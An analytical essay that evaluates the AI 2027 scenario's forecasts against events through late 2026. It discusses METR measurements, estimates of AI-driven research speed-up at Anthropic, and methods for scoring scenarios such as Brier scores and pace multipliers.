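The corrected time-horizon curve reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from the 15 minutes of March 2025 requires almost nine doublings in 21 months, or one every 2.4 months. At Kokotajlo's April estimate of four months per doubling, 15 minutes would grow to only about nine and a half hours in that time. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since then. The curve was still fairly flat in 2025, so keeping pace with it was easier that year than it would be in 2026.

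METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some abilities remained exponential, but that the models were weaker where no computer could check the answer. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful.

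### Faster progress at Anthropic

The authors' biggest change of mind followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

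The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

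Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly what remains if 80% of the extra speed comes from AI. They concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Five months ahead after 19 months would be a pace multiplier of about 1.26, but this number isn't comparable with the earlier gradings of 65% and 70–90%. Those gradings averaged several measures of how far AI had come since April 2025, while the November figure is an estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at one company at one moment. That speedup can be ahead of the scenario even if overall progress is behind it.

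AI 2027's uplift of 1.9 at the end of 2026 isn't directly comparable with METR's figures, because it applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of progress. Overall progress in the scenario would therefore be about 1.45 times as fast, less than the 1.7 estimated for Anthropic two months earlier. But with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share, actual progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, which would put reality somewhat behind the scenario.

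A speed-up of this size also implies that AI is helping individual researchers a great deal, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computing power grows at its usual rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

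The authors had not expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Kokotajlo had also given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029. A SAR is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the November update, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. The scenario has it arriving in August or September of that year. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

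Their methods gave SAR dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from running their existing model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Three months earlier, the model had given those runs a very low probability, so they may be a poor guide to what comes next. A simpler extrapolation of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027.

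Other readers of METR's assessment were more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the authors had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggested that much of Anthropic's progress may come from more computing power for experiments, which would mean that AI contributed less. He also pointed out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings are not evidence that AI better than experts at everything would soon follow. People with longer timelines doubt that it would, because they think progress in other fields depends on collecting data in those fields. Tadepalli found such a bottleneck plausible but didn't take a side.

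The evidence on research taste is mixed too. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. The useless test designs in METR's November update came from work closer to research where nobody knows the answer yet. An AI that is weak at this could still greatly speed up a company's research as long as people decide what to work on, but it would not be a superhuman AI researcher.

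## How should a scenario be scored?

The scorecards for AI 2027 disagree partly because their makers used different rules. The standard rules for scoring forecasts don't resolve the disagreement, because they require probabilities and a scenario gives almost none. For example, AI 2027 describes China stealing a model in February 2027 but doesn't give a probability for the theft.

The Brier score is a common rule for scoring forecasts on yes/no questions. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

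The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.22 if they say 60%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and Metaculus's logarithmic rule is another.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions, since each question has only one outcome. If the true probability is 70%, the two forecasts have expected Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.22, and it takes more than 300 independent questions before that gap is twice its standard error. The AI 2027 team graded only 15 numerical predictions.

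Nobody who writes a scenario is certain of every sentence, so treating each sentence as a forecast of 100% would penalize writers for beliefs they never held. Under that method, the Brier score would equal the share of sentences that turned out false.

### Why a good scenario gets things wrong

Suppose a scenario contains ten independent milestones, each with an 80% chance of happening on time. On average eight will, but the chance that all ten will is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even an author who judged every probability correctly would therefore miss at least one milestone almost nine times in ten. Kokotajlo accepts this in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, where he said that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims.

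The milestones in AI 2027 aren't independent, because faster progress would bring most of them forward together. Suppose progress is fast with probability two-thirds and slow otherwise, and each milestone has a 95% chance of happening if it is fast and a 50% chance if it is slow. Each milestone still has an 80% chance overall, and the expected number is still eight. But all ten now happen about 40% of the time, while in the slow case only five happen on average. Correlation makes very good and very bad records more common. It also makes a run of hits less impressive, since they may all follow from one correct guess about speed.

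A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a more extreme example. If each pixel in an image has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white, the most likely image is completely black, yet almost every image produced this way is about half white. The commenter suggested predicting a summary instead, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date.

One of the scenario's authors described a similar problem in the same discussion. They thought that some big algorithmic improvements would probably arrive before the superhuman coder (SC), so they picked the likeliest candidates, including neuralese, even though each one might have had less than a 50% chance of arriving that quickly. If AI companies never adopt neuralese, a scorer who counts hits and misses will record a miss, even if other big improvements arrive before the SC.

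### The most likely path and the median date

Dates have a similar problem. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the scenario to a building project. Someone who plans a project by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step usually finishes late. Wars, tariffs and new laws can delay AI by years, but the time a lucky breakthrough can save is limited. If each of five steps most likely takes four months but takes six on average, the plan totals 20 months, while the average total is 30.

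The essay therefore predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast, and said a more visible warning to readers would have been better. It also noted that forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold had the same shape at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. On this view, critics who treat 2027 as the authors' median are faulting them for a forecast they didn't make.

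This defence could excuse any delay. If there is no SC by 2028, the authors can reply that their medians were later, and if there is still none by 2031, Lifland can point to a range that ran past 2050. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* said the authors' caveats about speed made evaluation "annoying".

The defence is legitimate for the first delay, because the authors published their later medians alongside the scenario, but it gets weaker with each year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028, so he thought AGI was as likely as not by then, and its absence in 2032 would count against him. The scorer has to use the forecasts as they stood in April 2025, because the authors have since moved their dates later and then earlier again, and anyone allowed to pick among those versions could defend almost any outcome.

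Scoring the authors' stated probabilities avoids the confusion between mode and median, but one question gives little evidence about whose forecasts are better. Astral Codex Ten called the story an 80th percentile fast scenario, which implies about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. Applying that 20% to a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 gives a Brier score of 0.04 if none arrives and 0.64 if one does, where lower is better. A sceptic at 2% would score almost zero or 0.96. The sceptic would therefore do better by only 0.04 if there is no SC, but worse by 0.32 if there is one.

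Stated probabilities can also expose errors that a comparison with the scenario hides. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put AI's acceleration of its own development five months ahead of the story. By that standard, AI 2027 did well and was, if anything, too slow. But only three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance, for a Brier score above 0.92. That score is a little harsh because they chose the threshold after seeing METR's estimate, which makes almost any surprise look worse, but the error was still large.

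### What counts as on time

People disagree about whether AI 2027 was right about computer-using agents, and the answer depends on the scoring rules. AI 2027 predicted a score of 65% on the OSWorld benchmark in "mid 2025". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on 29 September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% on 3 October using ten attempts.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hit or miss, with a deadline of 31 August | Miss |
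| Hit or miss, with five weeks' grace | Hit |
| Pace, if "mid 2025" means the end of June | 50% |
| Pace, if it means the end of July | 67% |
| Pace, if it means the end of August | 83% |

None of the five verdicts accounts for a change in the benchmark. The scenario referred to the original OSWorld, but the new scores came from a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. One critic estimated that the best system would have scored only about 56% on the original. The reply was that the correction had not made the test consistently easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to 36% on the new version, but OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Because scores moved that much in both directions, nobody can say whether any system would have reached 65% on the original test in October.

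Counting hits is easy to understand and works for events with no number attached, such as China nationalising its AI research. But it treats a milestone that is five weeks late the same as one that never happens, unless the grader allows partial credit. The size of that credit is arbitrary. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit.

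Pace multipliers handle lateness better, and they can be turned into new dates. A month's uncertainty about a deadline also matters less over time, since it is a fifth of five months but only a twentieth of 20. However, a multiplier only works for a quantity that grows, and only if its starting value was estimated correctly. The starting estimate for AI R&D uplift was bad, and one author wrote in the AI Futures Project's comments that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh.

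A multiplier can also make a failed forecast look merely slow. If AI progress stopped for good in 2028, the multiplier would shrink every year, but the scenario would not clearly become false in any particular year. A pace score should therefore come with a cutoff chosen in advance. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does something similar for *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It grades the essay's major predictions and lists beforehand the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

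### Which predictions should count

Graders also have to decide which predictions the scenario makes. *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 of them, and its author asks readers to report any that the tracker extracted or interpreted incorrectly. Splitting one claim into several gives it more weight in the average. The authors' own average was 75% across predictions but at most 66% across categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power.

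Neither average is neutral. Counting every prediction equally favours the scenario for having a long supplement about computing power, while counting categories equally means that one uncertain estimate can count as much as seven well-supported ones. At Second Thoughts, Newman objected that even the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacentre construction, neither of which directly measures what AI can do in the real world. Someone who cares mainly about an intelligence explosion should give uplift the most weight, as Newman did, and accept that the evidence for it is poor. Both averages were published, so readers can choose between them.

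Predictions that were already true at publication, such as the passage on training models to follow a written specification, should earn no points. A grader could leave these out, but the remaining predictions would still vary in how easy they were to make. Scoring the scenario against another forecast accounts for all these differences. If both forecasters would have given an event a 99% chance, neither gains an advantage over the other when it happens.

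The same reasoning applies to the early chapters as a whole. Suppose a reader thinks there's a 20% chance that the scenario's account of 2027 is broadly right. If its supporters gave some 2025 milestone an 80% chance and sceptics gave it 60%, reaching it should raise the reader's 20% to 25%. If both sides gave it 80%, reaching it should leave the 20% unchanged.

Many of the 2025 predictions seem closer to the second kind. One sceptic commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* said that their technical expectations diverged from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when Agent-2 comes close to automating AI research. Another commenter doubted that even a hardcore sceptic would have made much larger errors about mid-2025. The AI Futures Project guessed in February 2026 that even at the end of that year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

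### Compared with whom?

A rival forecast is most useful when someone makes it at the same time, about the same events, while expecting something different. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, meets the last condition very well. Lunt, a programmer, read AI 2027 and published a list of opposing predictions for the end of 2027, including these:

- AI is still not meaningfully improving itself and does not outperform most coders or AI researchers.
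- Language models still reason in text, and people broadly acknowledge that they are reaching a plateau.
- AI can beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before.
- AI does not produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident.

Lunt reasoned that language models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking that makes new connections. Several commenters said the technical argument was wrong about how the models retain information from earlier in a text.

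The two sides disagreed less about 2027 than the list suggests. Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the predictions in the median case. Kokotajlo, whose median for the SC was by then 2029, also thought it probably wouldn't arrive by the end of 2027. Lunt estimated 2050 but called that number almost worthless, and was fairly confident only that the SC wouldn't arrive before about 2037. They therefore disagree mainly about the decade after 2027, and an uneventful 2027 would do little to resolve that disagreement.

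Some of Lunt's predictions can already be checked. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores ten predictions about AI's abilities, reports that Anthropic's models finished two Pokémon games in May and June 2026, so the video game prediction looks good. The prediction about breakthroughs has failed, because in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. METR's finding that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the first prediction. Lunt had the advantage of writing months after AI 2027. Lunt's list gives no probabilities, so, like the scenario, it can't be given a Brier score.

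Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many more forecasters with 18 months of events. He included himself.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 or later | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
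| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| AI 2027 | Largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | Anthropic had about $65 billion |

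Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, citing its authors' estimate that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

A pace of 70% looks better in this comparison, because most other forecasters underestimated progress by more than AI 2027 overestimated it. But the comparison is loose, because Todd was not scoring everyone on the same questions. AI 2027 made no prediction about FrontierMath, and the superforecasters never received a pace multiplier. There is also a selection problem, because AI 2027 deliberately described a fast scenario, and fast scenarios will look best whenever progress beats most people's expectations. AI 2027 deserves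 some credit for leaning in the right direction, but that doesn't show it was right about why progress would be fast.

A good comparison should also include simple algorithms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a large tournament on existential risk, in which superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions. Both groups beat members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. AI 2027's figures for 2025 and 2026 come mostly from extending trend lines, so the fairest test of those chapters is whether their adjustments improved on the plain trend.

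### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Many people took AI 2027 seriously because Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the first three years.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
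| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The essay correctly predicted the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. It wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease and excitement about AI would fade that year, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had also overestimated AI propaganda. But he underestimated chatbot use. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by his account the number was in the billions.

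This record shows why nobody should score a scenario as if its author were certain. Seven of the 26 predictions with a clear result were wrong, so treating each as a 100% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But this comparison leaves out most of the skill, which lay in thinking of those 26 predictions in 2021.

The grader tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for things no trend pointed to. The grader then multiplied the difficulty by a correctness score from 0 to 2, and Kokotajlo's predictions averaged 3.37. Isaac Asimov's had averaged 2.50 on the same scale, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. The grader spent about an hour on the ratings, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.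 The results give a reasonable impression of a good forecast, but they aren't accurate to two decimal places.

When Collier asked how far this record should raise confidence in AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 covers fewer years, which should make it easier to get right. But he said that for the 2021 essay he had to foresee only the steps from text predictors to chatbots, to models that reason in text, and then to agents. AI 2027 also predicts new architectures, AIs that keep learning after training, huge organisations of AIs and an intelligence explosion. He also thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. His record is good evidence that he can predict where a technology is heading a few years out, but much weaker evidence that he can predict what happens once AI does the research.
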